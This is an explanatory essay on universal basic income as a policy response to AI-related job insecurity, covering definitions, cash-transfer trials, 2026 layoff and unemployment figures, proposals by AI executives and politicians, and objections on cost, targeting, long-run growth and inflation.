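# Universal Basic Income as a Response to AI-Driven Job Insecurity: Objections and Evidence from Long-Term Cash Experiments

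## What a universal basic income is and why AI has brought it back

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that promotes UBI, defines it as "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis" in a note beside Matu Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026) on its website.

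Under that definition, a UBI is paid in cash, not vouchers or free services, and arrives every month or so rather than as a single large grant. Because it goes to individuals, a woman who leaves her husband keeps her payment. Rich people receive it too, though the tax system may take the money back from them later. Nobody has to look for work or account for what they spend. The definition does not set an amount, so $50 a month and $1,500 a month would both qualify, and people who support a UBI may want very different things.

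For decades, campaigners argued for a universal basic income without relying on automation. BIEN (2026), in an article on AI and layoffs, argued that the best case for it "never needed a prediction that paid work would vanish", and its writer recalled thinking that Andrew Yang, a 2020 Democratic presidential candidate, brought automation into the debate too early. Since then, employers have begun to cite AI as a reason for layoffs, the heads of several AI companies have proposed their own income schemes, and government ministers have begun to discuss the idea publicly.

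### One household, four schemes

Three other policies superficially resemble a UBI. In an example with amounts invented for easy arithmetic, Maya earns $3,000 a month as a nurse and her partner, Tom, earns $2,000 as a copywriter. The table shows what each scheme would pay them per month, before any taxes that finance it.

| Scheme | Both work ($5,000 earned) | Tom loses his job ($3,000 earned) | Both lose their jobs (nothing earned) |
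|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $1,000 per adult | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Guaranteed income of $1,000 per adult, open to households earning under $2,500 | $0 | $0 | $2,000, if the scheme selects them |
| Negative income tax: $2,000 per couple, less half of what they earn | $0 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Means-tested unemployment benefit: $1,600 per couple, less all they earn | $0 | $0 | $1,600, while both look for work |

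A guaranteed income is regular cash paid without work conditions to a selected group, often people on low incomes. Organisers commonly pick a city and an income ceiling, then choose recipients by lottery because their budget covers only some of those who qualify. Maya's salary puts the couple over the ceiling even after Tom loses his job.

Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people whose income falls below a set level, and pays them less as they earn more. Here the payment is $2,000 minus half of earnings, which leaves $500 when Maya alone is working and reaches zero at $4,000. A UBI can leave the couple with the same income. Suppose the government pays them their $2,000 and finances it with a 50% tax on all earnings. When Maya earns $3,000, they pay $1,500 in tax, receive $2,000, and end up $500 ahead. But the UBI reaches Tom in his own name whatever anyone earned that month,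 while under a negative income tax the tax office has to know Maya's salary before it can work out what to send.

Means-tested unemployment benefit depends on both the household's income and the claimant's behaviour. Its weakness is that taking work may not raise the household's income. If the couple have both lost their jobs and Tom finds weekend work for $800, their benefit falls by $800 and they still have $1,600. They would have $2,400 with the negative income tax and $2,800 with the UBI.

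Many countries also run unemployment insurance, which pays people according to their past employment. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the business magazine Fortune that people who have been out of work for a long time or have held few jobs cannot count on it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). This particularly affects young people, because someone who never gets a first job builds up no entitlement.

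### What the trials have tested

Almost no trial has tested the full proposal. The Stanford Basic Income Lab counts 163 pilot programmes in the United States, 41 of them active when Rogelberg wrote. The recipients are usually people on low incomes, so by the definitions above most of these pilots are guaranteed income schemes.

One of the newest pilots is far from a universal basic income. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run an "AI Dividend" that, according to BIEN, sends $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The initial funding of about $300,000 would cover only a year of payments to 25 people.

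Recipients in a scheme like that know the money will stop, so few of them would sensibly give up a career because of it. The money also comes from outside the group, so recipients don't pay higher taxes to finance one another, as they would under a national UBI. Even a few thousand recipients spread over a city are too few to change local wages or rents. A trial in Kenya covers whole villages, with payments that last up to twelve years, but donors finance it too. Trials in Finland and Germany have paid individuals for shorter periods.

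The better trials do let researchers measure something narrower, which is how the payment affected the people who got it. In these randomised trials, researchers assign people or villages by lot either to receive the payment or to join a control group that receives nothing. If people volunteered for the money instead, they might differ from everyone else, for example by being more ambitious or already planning to quit their jobs, and nobody could separate those differences from the effect of the cash. A lottery spreads such traits across both groups. Both groups also live through the same outside events, such as a recession, so the gap between them still measures what the payment did in that labour market.

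The lottery never balances the groups perfectly, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The usual level is 95%, meaning that if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals built this way would contain the true effect. Suppose a trial pays 1,000 people and follows 1,000 others as the control group. Two years later, 70% of the paid group have jobs, against 72% of the control group. The best estimate is that the payment cut employment by two percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. This result doesn't establish that cash has no effect on work, because a fall of five points, which would concern a government, also fits the data. With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from a fall of about 15 points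 to a rise of about 11.

### AI and jobs at the end of 2026

The most-quoted figures on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October and the highest November total since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The summary also reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, and 214,218 since the firm began tracking the category in 2023. About two-thirds of the cuts attributed to AI since 2023 were therefore announced in 2026.

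Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of the year, Blumenfeld reported, 41% fewer than a year earlier, while hiring plans rose 36%. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92% after a very high total in 2025. The share of cuts attributed to AI has climbed from about 5% to 21%, partly because those cuts increased and partly because the overall total shrank.

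The monthly figures for AI-attributed job cuts vary widely. BIEN, citing the firm's reports, gave 38,579 for May, a record and 40% of that month's total. The number fell to roughly 1,300 by October and was sixteen times higher in November. Swings that large probably reflect when a few big companies publish their plans more than any change in what AI can do. The range of companies citing AI has widened, though. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quoted Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that those citing it in November included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies".

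A count like this includes announced cuts, some of which will not take effect for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count also depends on the reasons employers give. BIEN, which has an interest in a large number, conceded that companies can use AI as a respectable explanation for ordinary cost-cutting. The count can be too low if employers deny AI's role. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate layoffs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and Rogelberg noted that the company had earlier denied that the reductions were about AI.

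Layoff counts leave out people who are harmed without being laid off, such as a freelance designer whose clients gradually leave or a graduate whom nobody hires.

Unemployment figures show little sign of a shock so far. The US rate fell to 4% in November, according to *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Scripps News. It was 4.3% in May, the record month for AI-attributed cuts, though employers still added a net 172,000 jobs that month. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The unemployment rate can fall in a month like that because it comes from a survey of households rather than employers, and because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

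Research suggests that AI may be making it harder for young people to start careers in the most exposed occupations, meaning those whose tasks AI can already do in large part. According to BIEN's summary of its study, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found no clear effect on unemployment in these occupations, but tentative evidence that workers aged 22 to 25 are entering them at lower rates. 中财网 likewise reported that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI, with early-career workers more affected than others. The national unemployment rate can miss this kind of loss because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. The evidence so far covers only a few years.

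Public debate often confuses forecasts with measurements. Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over fifteen years and create a similar number, as Mureithi reported. That is about 53,000 jobs lost a year, with a net effect near zero. She expects difficulty in matching workers to the new jobs, because a bank clerk in her fifties may not be able to take the job that replaces hers. Experts told a German parliamentary advisory board in September 2026 that AI is currently a job changer rather than a job killer, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“* (2026). Others expect far worse, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans".

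Job insecurity can affect people who are still employed, even if the forecasts behind it never come true. They may accept a pay freeze or put off having a child because they think their work could disappear. Layoff counts and unemployment rates do not measure these effects. Unemployment benefit is not designed to cover people who still have jobs, whereas a UBI would pay them now. On the evidence of late 2026, the argument that AI calls for a basic income relies more on insecurity and forecasts than on jobs already lost, with the hiring of young workers as the main exception.

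### What ministers have said

The politicians who have raised the idea have been more guarded than the headlines about them. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister and a longtime technology investor, told the Financial Times in late January 2026 that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land" industries that disappear, with "some sort of UBI, some sort of lifelong learning mechanism as well". His quoted words do not commit the government to anything and are looser than Rogelberg's article, which presented the government as weighing the introduction of a UBI.

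In Germany, Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister from the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU), made the first move in March 2026, when he named a basic income as part of the solution to disruption in the labour market. He added that people need purposeful activity and "can't simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad", as translated in osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses*. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reported that by October he had dropped the phrase "unconditional basic income" as too loaded but would still look closely at the concept. He preferred to spend the revenue from new taxes on AI business on retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

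In early November, a journalist at the government's digital summit asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who leads the same party, about basic income. He replied that he had always been somewhat reserved about the idea and saw its many disadvantages. He then said that AI would change the world of work so fundamentally that "many of these aspects" would need thought in the coming years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). Because the party officially opposes a basic income, the newspaper took this as a hint of sympathy. Two weeks later, Mureithi wrote for BIEN that Merz had acknowledged that basic income "deserves serious consideration", which is stronger than what he said.

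## The case for a basic income when jobs become insecure

Supporters want a UBI for several reasons, and a person can accept some without accepting the rest. Only some of the reasons depend on AI destroying a great deal of paid work.

### When wages no longer reach most households

Most households get most of their money from wages. Martin Ford, the futurist who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, has argued for more than fifteen years that automation could cut off this income. Workers who lose their wages spend less, so companies lose customers just when they can produce more than ever. In Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, Ford argued that society must "find a mechanism to get purchasing power into the hands of consumers". He proposes a UBI.

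Companies don't automatically lose customers when they replace workers, though. Suppose Tom's agency replaces him with a $100 subscription to a writing tool. It saves $1,900 a month, which its owners or clients can spend instead of Tom. Total spending falls only if they save more of the money than he did. Richer people usually save more, so Ford may well be right that spending would fall, but it's hard to guess by how much.

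He adds that AI threatens well-paid professionals in particular. The top 10% of US earners account for nearly half of consumer spending, according to Moody's Analytics figures that Quartz cited. If many of them lost their jobs, the damage would be severe, but a UBI of $10,000 a year would replace very little of what a household earning $250,000 used to spend.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei worries more about who receives the income than about lost customers. Governments usually fear that taxing people to reduce inequality will slow growth. If AI does most mental work better than people can, Amodei expects growth to come easily, and the problem becomes "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". He puts income support last, after measuring what AI is doing to jobs and funding policies that keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which tops up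 the pay of someone who has to take a lower-paid job. He thinks long-term income support becomes likely only if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". That support could take the form of UBI, and taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance it.

So his case depends on a lasting fall in the demand for human work, which many economists doubt will happen. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that comparative advantage will protect workers. Under this principle, even if machines are better at everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the other work to people. Amodei thinks AI may advance too fast for this protection to work. An unemployment rate of 4% doesn't settle the disagreement, because both are talking about the future.

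Governments would also have to be able to tax the income wherever it went. The United States taxes wages much more heavily than capital, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in a policy framework. If income moves from wages to profits, tax revenue shrinks relative to the economy just as more people need help. Ford also worries that mass unemployment could arrive before AI has produced the wealth meant to pay for the UBI.

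### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk also expects AI to displace workers, but he promises far more money than a basic income. In a post on X quoted by Quartz, he predicted "universal high income (not merely basic income)", with the best medical care, food and housing for everyone. He expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as few as 10 (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). In April 2026 he wrote that a universal high income, paid by federal government cheque, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" (The Washington Times, 2026). He expected no inflation, because AI and robots would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

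The logic is sound but incomplete. If the cheques raise total spending by 10% and the economy produces 12% more, prices need not rise. If it produces only 3% more, they rise by about 7%. Musk's argument therefore depends on the extra output arriving before the cheques, or at least alongside them. The output also has to include the things people would buy with the money, and robots can't make more land near good schools, however many cars they might build.

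Musk's post mentioned neither an amount nor a tax. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist, a scholar who has campaigned for a UBI for decades, called the inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He expects that the government would at some point have to tax wealthier people to limit their spending. He also regards "high income" as a rebranding, since the usual definition of a UBI sets no upper limit.

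### Paying people without asking whether AI took the job

If a government compensated only workers displaced by AI, officials would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Suppose Tom's agency lays him off in the month it buys the writing tool, but it has also just lost its biggest client. The employer's explanation would not help much in deciding which event cost him his job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs "is blaming AI, whether or not it really is about AI", as Futurism's *Honest Man* reported. A compensation fund would make such explanations even less reliable because money would depend on them.

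A universal payment avoids having to determine who has been displaced. Anthropic partly conceded this, writing that support linked to displacement is better targeted but harder to administer, while broad payments are simple but may lack precision.

Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't require proof that AI caused a job loss either. If Tom has worked long enough to qualify, it pays him whether a machine replaced him or his employer lost a client. The difficulty of proving the cause is therefore a good reason not to set up a special fund for people harmed by AI, but it does not by itself favour a UBI over better unemployment insurance. A UBI would have the advantage only if much of the harm took forms that unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as a fall in a freelancer's rates.

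### Money that continues when work begins

A UBI continues when the recipient finds a job. Widerquist describes it as a market economy in which the lowest possible income is above zero, with earnings added on top. People would pay tax on their earnings, so how much they gain from working depends on the tax rate. But someone who moves between short contracts would not have to report each one or wait for benefits to restart when it ended.

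A UBI could also reach people who never qualify for unemployment insurance or who use up their entitlement before they find work. Anthropic cited research showing that household spending drops sharply when benefits run out and that other programmes fill only part of the gap. Many US states also still process claims on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to add emergency payments and sent out billions of dollars in error. Worldwide, only 52% of people have any social protection.

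Other people qualify for a means-tested benefit but never claim it, because the forms are too difficult, they are ashamed to ask, or they fear having to repay money after a mistake. Since a UBI goes to everyone, claiming it would not identify anyone as poor. A recession would not overwhelm the payment office, which would send the same number of payments as the month before.

A universal payment can still miss people, such as those without a bank account or a fixed address, because the state has to know who they are and have a way to pay them. The poorest would gain only if the government kept the benefits that give them more than the UBI would. If it abolished disability support to help fund the scheme, some current recipients could end up worse off.

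### Room to retrain or refuse

Many long-standing supporters value a basic income mainly for the freedom it gives people. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a co-founder of BIEN, and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght set out this view in their 2017 book *Basic Income*. Because the payment is universal, people can take work that pays little but that they enjoy or learn from, such as an apprenticeship. They can also turn down a bad job, since the payment carries no obligation to work. The same money could support someone while a new business finds its first customers, which the Kenyan trial tests.

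In a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman founded, some recipients went back to school or earned certificates. One took a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). These examples show how the money can help, but not whether recipients made these choices more often than the control group did.

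The size of the payment matters. With $1,000 a month and Maya's salary, Tom could spend two years training as an electrician, but a single copywriter who pays $1,500 in rent could not do that on $1,000 alone. The duration matters too, because few people would start a three-year course if the payments lasted only one year.

Refusing a bad job puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs a person to do it. If software can do the work, the employer can buy the software instead. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in April, Altman relayed a senior Republican's fear that "way too much leverage is going to be with capital". The argument about refusing bad jobs is therefore most convincing when there are plenty of jobs but moving between them is difficult, while Ford's and Amodei's arguments are most convincing when jobs are disappearing for good.

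### A share in common knowledge

AI systems learn from huge amounts of text, images and code that other people made. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress when he spoke to Semafor, argued that AI companies' wealth is "built off our data, our ideas, our work" and that the gains should go back to the public. Mureithi similarly called for a fairer distribution of "the wealth we collectively help create".

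The idea is much older than AI. In 1797, Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen, financed by a tax on inherited land. Van Parijs and Vanderborght apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that people owe most of their income to technology and institutions inherited from earlier generations, and that a basic income gives everyone a share of that inheritance.

A critic could object that anyone may learn from a library without owing its authors a salary, and that AI companies already contribute to society through taxes and useful products. The argument that these companies owe the public a basic income holds only if learning from common knowledge obliges them to give more than they already do.

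Even then, it is not obvious why everyone should get the same amount. If the debt is for data, a novelist with twenty books in the training set has a stronger claim than someone who never wrote anything online. Equal payments make more sense if the debt is for inherited knowledge, because nobody alive did much to create it. Bores would also pay only Americans, which is awkward because the text came from all over the world.

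This argument doesn't depend on job losses, so it would hold even if AI created more work than it destroyed. It also ties the payment to the income AI generates rather than to what people need, and the two may differ widely.

### Altman's turn from cash to shares

Altman was for years one of the best-known supporters of regular cash payments. In July 2025 he told a podcast host that he was still "kind of excited about universal basic income". JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* reports that in the spring of 2026 he told The Atlantic he no longer believed in it "as much as I once did". Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute", the processing power that AI runs on, "or in equities or something else".

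The change was mostly in emphasis. Gardels noted in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Altman had already suggested an annual levy of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, paid in shares to a public fund. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest on every citizen's behalf and could pay them the returns directly, but it did not settle where the fund's money would come from. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

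In June, Altman asked to meet Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, who wanted the public to own 50% of the big AI companies. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted public ownership but could not support 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares, partly to ease political pressure on the company. Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), a Persian-language account of that report, valued the stake at about $42.6 billion and added that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up 5% as well.

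OpenAI's stake comes to about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would send each person $5 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at that rate, the fund would need $300,000 per person. Ownership can replace a basic income only if AI companies grow enormously or hand over far more than 5% of their shares. The payout would also shrink whenever share prices fell.

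Other transfers have started on a similar scale. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and Musk announced a gift of SpaceX stock for American children. Diamandis (2026) estimates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that together they equal about two days of the country's pay.

The better argument for shares is about power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the worry that people who depend on a government cheque have little bargaining power once nobody needs their labour, because they cannot strike as workers can. Shareholders can vote and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. But Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support pensioners and disabled people whose work employers do not value highly, and that a person with a UBI could use it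 to buy shares. Public ownership is clearly better than cash only if many people would not buy shares themselves, or if widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners.

### Now, or only if jobs disappear

Supporters also disagree about when payments should start. Widerquist says the need is "here, now, and overdue". He points out that US unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s despite decades of automation, but says most of the gains went to the richest 1% while everyone else got stagnant pay and less certain work. Van Parijs has also argued for decades for the highest sustainable UBI. BIEN's writers argue similarly, and Mureithi wants the case to be about "more than managing mass unemployment". None of these arguments depends on AI causing a shortage of jobs.

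Anthropic's policy framework ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends measures such as wage insurance and investment accounts for every American, and at about 10%, longer unemployment benefits. UBI is only one candidate for a third stage, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and even for that stage Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Unemployment in the United States is 4%, far below that level.

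Bores wants Congress to act before a handful of companies have captured the gains from AI, because taking them back later would be harder. Payments under his "AI Dividend" would begin automatically when the economy crossed certain thresholds, funded by a tax on AI use and government stakes in AI companies. Recipients would not have to prove that AI took their job, but Tom could lose his work in an otherwise good year and get nothing because the thresholds had not been met.

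A trigger based on the unemployment rate alone would miss underemployed people, such as a would-be programmer working in a café. Anthropic uses that rate as its main signal, but it also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of national income that goes to workers.

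## Objections: cost, targeting, the value of work, and other remedies

Anthropic is hesitant about when a basic income should start, but many economists think a government should never introduce one. One reason is that they expect recipients to work less, which the trials can test directly. The economists' other objections, usually starting with cost, rest more on arithmetic, economic models and political judgement.

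### The gross cost

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. This is 60% of the record $5.40 trillion that the federal government collected in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The government spent $7.40 trillion that year, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Borrowing the full cost of the UBI would have raised the deficit from $1.99 trillion to more than $5.2 trillion.

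A Treasury official put this year's deficit at 6.2% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $32 trillion. The UBI would cost about 10% of GDP. To pay for it with taxes without changing the deficit, the federal government would have to raise its receipts from about 17% of GDP to about 27%.

Estimates of a UBI's cost differ partly because people count different recipients. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, put the cost of $1,000 a month for "every American" at $3.7 trillion, or half the federal budget. Paying all 342 million residents would cost more, at $4.1 trillion, and paying only adults would cost less. Corinth (2026), writing with Joshua Bandoch in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, refers only to trillions in extra federal spending. By any of these estimates, a UBI would be one of the federal government's largest programs.

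Supporters reply that a government which pays for a UBI with taxes hands much of the money back to the people who paid them.

### Four people and a flat tax

Suppose a country pays each of its four adults $12,000 a year and charges a flat 25% tax on all income to cover the cost.

| Income before | Payment | Tax at 25% | Net gain or loss | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
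| $24,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | $30,000 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 | $102,000 |
| **Total: $192,000** | **$48,000** | **$48,000** | **$0** | **$192,000** |

The gross cost is $48,000, a quarter of the country's income, and the budget balances. But the net transfer is only $18,000, all of it from the richest person to the two poorest. The other $30,000 goes out as payments and comes back as tax from the same people.

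The income at which someone neither gains nor loses is the payment divided by the tax rate: $12,000 / 0.25 = $48,000. That is also the average income of the four, because the break-even point always equals the average when a flat tax exactly covers the payments. In most countries a few very high incomes pull the average well above what a typical person earns, so most people would come out ahead, at least before anyone changed their behaviour.

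Critics are wrong to treat the $3.24 trillion as a loss to the country, because most of that money would stay with the people who have it now. The gross figure still matters because the government has to collect all of it, and that sets the tax rate. The person earning $48,000 would be no richer or poorer, but she would pay an extra 25 cents on every additional dollar she earns. If she already paid 30 cents in other taxes, she would keep $450 of a $1,000 bonus instead of $700.

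The tax rate might also have to rise. If the higher tax led everyone to earn 10% less, a 25% rate would raise only $43,200, and the government would need nearly 28% to pay the same $12,000. Supporters who quote only the $18,000 figure leave out this possible increase.

### What happens over a generation

A tax increase of that size could also change how much people save and whether they go to college. Economists can't observe these effects in a three-year trial, so they simulate them.

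Daruich and Fernández (2020), in *Universal Basic Income*, built a model of the US economy that follows people over their lifetimes. Parents decide how much time and money to spend on a child's skills. At 16, children receive whatever their parents hand over and decide whether to go to college. They then work, save, borrow up to a limit, have a child of their own, retire at 68 and die at 80. Wages go up and down unpredictably, and some people drop out of work for years. Daruich and Fernández adjusted the model until it matched surveys of American households.

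They then gave every household $11,000 a year in 2000 prices, about the poverty line for two adults. Taxes on labour income paid for it, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's account of the study. In the long run GDP fell by 12.9%, about half because people saved less, which left businesses with less capital, and about half because the supply of labour was smaller and less skilled. Higher taxes on pay made college less worthwhile, and the guaranteed payment reduced the need for rainy-day savings. Less capital meant lower wages, so the government had to raise tax rates again.

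Poorer adults alive when the payments began generally gained, but young people and later generations lost. If they had to choose before knowing whether they would be born rich or poor, they would give up as much as 9% of their consumption to live without the UBI. Parents' responses accounted for more than 40% of the long-run loss. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Daruich and Fernández (2024) report that large losses remain under several ways of financing the payment.

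Other models give different results. Luduvice (2019), which Daruich and Fernández discuss, tested a UBI of similar size and found that it made people better off in the long run. In that model, parents do not care about their children and nobody acquires skills, so one of the main harms cannot occur. Luduvice also used a consumption tax instead of a tax on pay. Daruich and Fernández tried a consumption tax in an earlier version of their paper and found that future generations gained a lot while current adults lost, but they attributed the gain to the change of tax, not to the UBI. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much parents would cut back on their children's education when taxes rise. Daruich and Fernández's assumptions about this fit evidence from much smaller cash transfers, but no rich country has ever raised taxes on this scale to pay for a UBI.

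They also modelled more automation by making long spells out of work more likely, raising productivity and making college-educated labour more important. Current adults then liked the UBI more and future generations liked it less, and the two economists concluded that it might be useful as a transitional policy. But they wrote before chatbots could draft legal documents or write software. If AI lowers the value of a degree, discouraging college does less damage, and their result would probably be less severe.

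### When income moves from wages to profits

Suppose software replaces the second and third people in the example, and the $72,000 they earned becomes profit for the company that uses it. Total income is still $192,000, so a 25% tax on all income still raises $48,000. A 25% tax on wages alone would raise only $30,000, because the only wages left are the first person's $120,000. The wage tax would have to rise to 40% to pay for the same UBI.

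The US government relies heavily on taxes on wages. It collected $3.32 trillion in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, 85% of it from individual income and payroll taxes, according to the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). About two-thirds of all receipts came through withholding, mostly from people's pay.

Growth from AI would help pay for a UBI, though perhaps less than people expect. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider four scenarios for the next thirty years. In the first, AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, everyone's income rises in proportion, and GDP ends up 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the government still collected about 17% of GDP, the extra revenue would be a little under 3% of GDP, or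 roughly a quarter of the UBI's cost. That revenue would also be needed elsewhere, because the CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% over the same period.

Their fourth scenario is closer to what AI executives describe. Productivity growth rises by one percentage point a year, unemployment rises by two points, and labour force participation falls by four. All the extra income goes to people in the top fifth who own capital. Growth on that scale might cover about half the cost of the UBI, but only if the government stopped taxing capital more lightly than wages.

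A supporter can answer that this is an argument for changing taxes. If profits grow as wages shrink, the money still exists, and a tax on profits or capital gains could collect it. Bores, for example, told Semafor he would let companies write off less of their AI spending when it leads to less work. This reply is economically sound but harder politically. Ford, who supports a UBI, admitted to Quartz that passing one would be "extraordinarily difficult", and in 2025 Congress gave businesses about $1.1 trillion in tax breaks over ten years.

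### Money for people who do not need it

Even a UBI that a government can afford may be a poor use of the money. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* objects that making payments universal means paying many people who are not poor. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, wrote in 2019 that governments should avoid making transfers to the same people they tax, which is what a UBI does. Daruich thinks early-childhood education or targeted cash would reduce inequality more effectively than a UBI.

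The four-person country shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the government pays $12,000 to anyone with no income and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone earning $24,000 then gets nothing, so only the person with no income receives money. The cost falls from $48,000 to $12,000, which a 6.25% tax covers. The poorest person is as well off as under the UBI, and the richest loses $7,500 instead of $18,000.

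UBI supporters reply that targeting moves the steep effective tax rates to the poor. Under the UBI, a person with no income who takes a job keeps 75 cents of each dollar she earns. Under the targeted scheme, she keeps less than 44 cents until she earns $24,000. A worker already earning $24,000 pays $1,500 in tax under the targeted scheme and receives no payment, while the UBI would leave her $6,000 better off. Whether the UBI wastes money depends on whether that worker needs help. If AI mostly puts people out of work, targeting looks better. If it mostly lowers the pay of people who still have jobs, she is one of the people a government would want to help.

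Critics also disagree about what would happen to existing benefits. Acemoglu called replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea", since people with serious health conditions could lose care while billionaires received cheques. The Daily Economy predicts that the government would instead pay the UBI on top of nearly everything it pays now, because agencies and interest groups defend their programmes.

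A government could avoid both outcomes by counting the UBI towards existing benefits. Someone who now receives $1,500 a month in disability support would get $1,000 as UBI and $500 as a top-up, so neither her income nor government spending on her would change. The same could work for pensions, which would substantially reduce the $3.24 trillion cost. But officials would still have to assess who is disabled, so the system would not become as simple as campaigners sometimes promise.

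### Prices and rents

Corinth also warns that a UBI would worsen inflation. The size of the effect would depend on where the money came from. If the government borrowed or created $3.24 trillion a year, it would add about 10% of GDP to people's incomes, and prices would surely rise unless output grew as fast. Musk is betting that it would.

A tax-funded UBI adds no income overall, but it moves money to people who spend more of what they get. If the richest person in the four-person example would have saved 30% of the $18,000 she gives up, and the others spend all of it, total spending rises by $5,400, or about 3% of national income. In Ford's imagined economy, with idle factories and too few customers, companies would mostly respond by producing more. With unemployment at its current low level in the United States, they would be more likely to raise prices.

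Rents are a harder case. If a city has too few flats and no room to build, and most tenants get an extra $500 a month, they will bid against one another and landlords will collect part of the UBI. Since people keep the payment when they move, some tenants could go somewhere cheaper, which they cannot always do when they depend on a local job. But some people won't want to leave their family, and others need to live near a hospital. There is little direct evidence on this, and even the Kenyan trial is a poor guide to rents in San Francisco.

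### Too early

Bourne also objects to the timing. He calls mass unemployment "speculative" and says it is fruitless to debate an unaffordable new entitlement for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". US unemployment has fallen slightly since he wrote that in April 2026. The Daily Economy similarly argues that workers will need help changing jobs, but that this does not require a permanent income. Ruth Porat, Google's president, has cited research by the MIT economist David Autor that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago. Ford doubts that new jobs will absorb workers this time, because AI replaces the ability to think, which people used to move into those earlier jobs.

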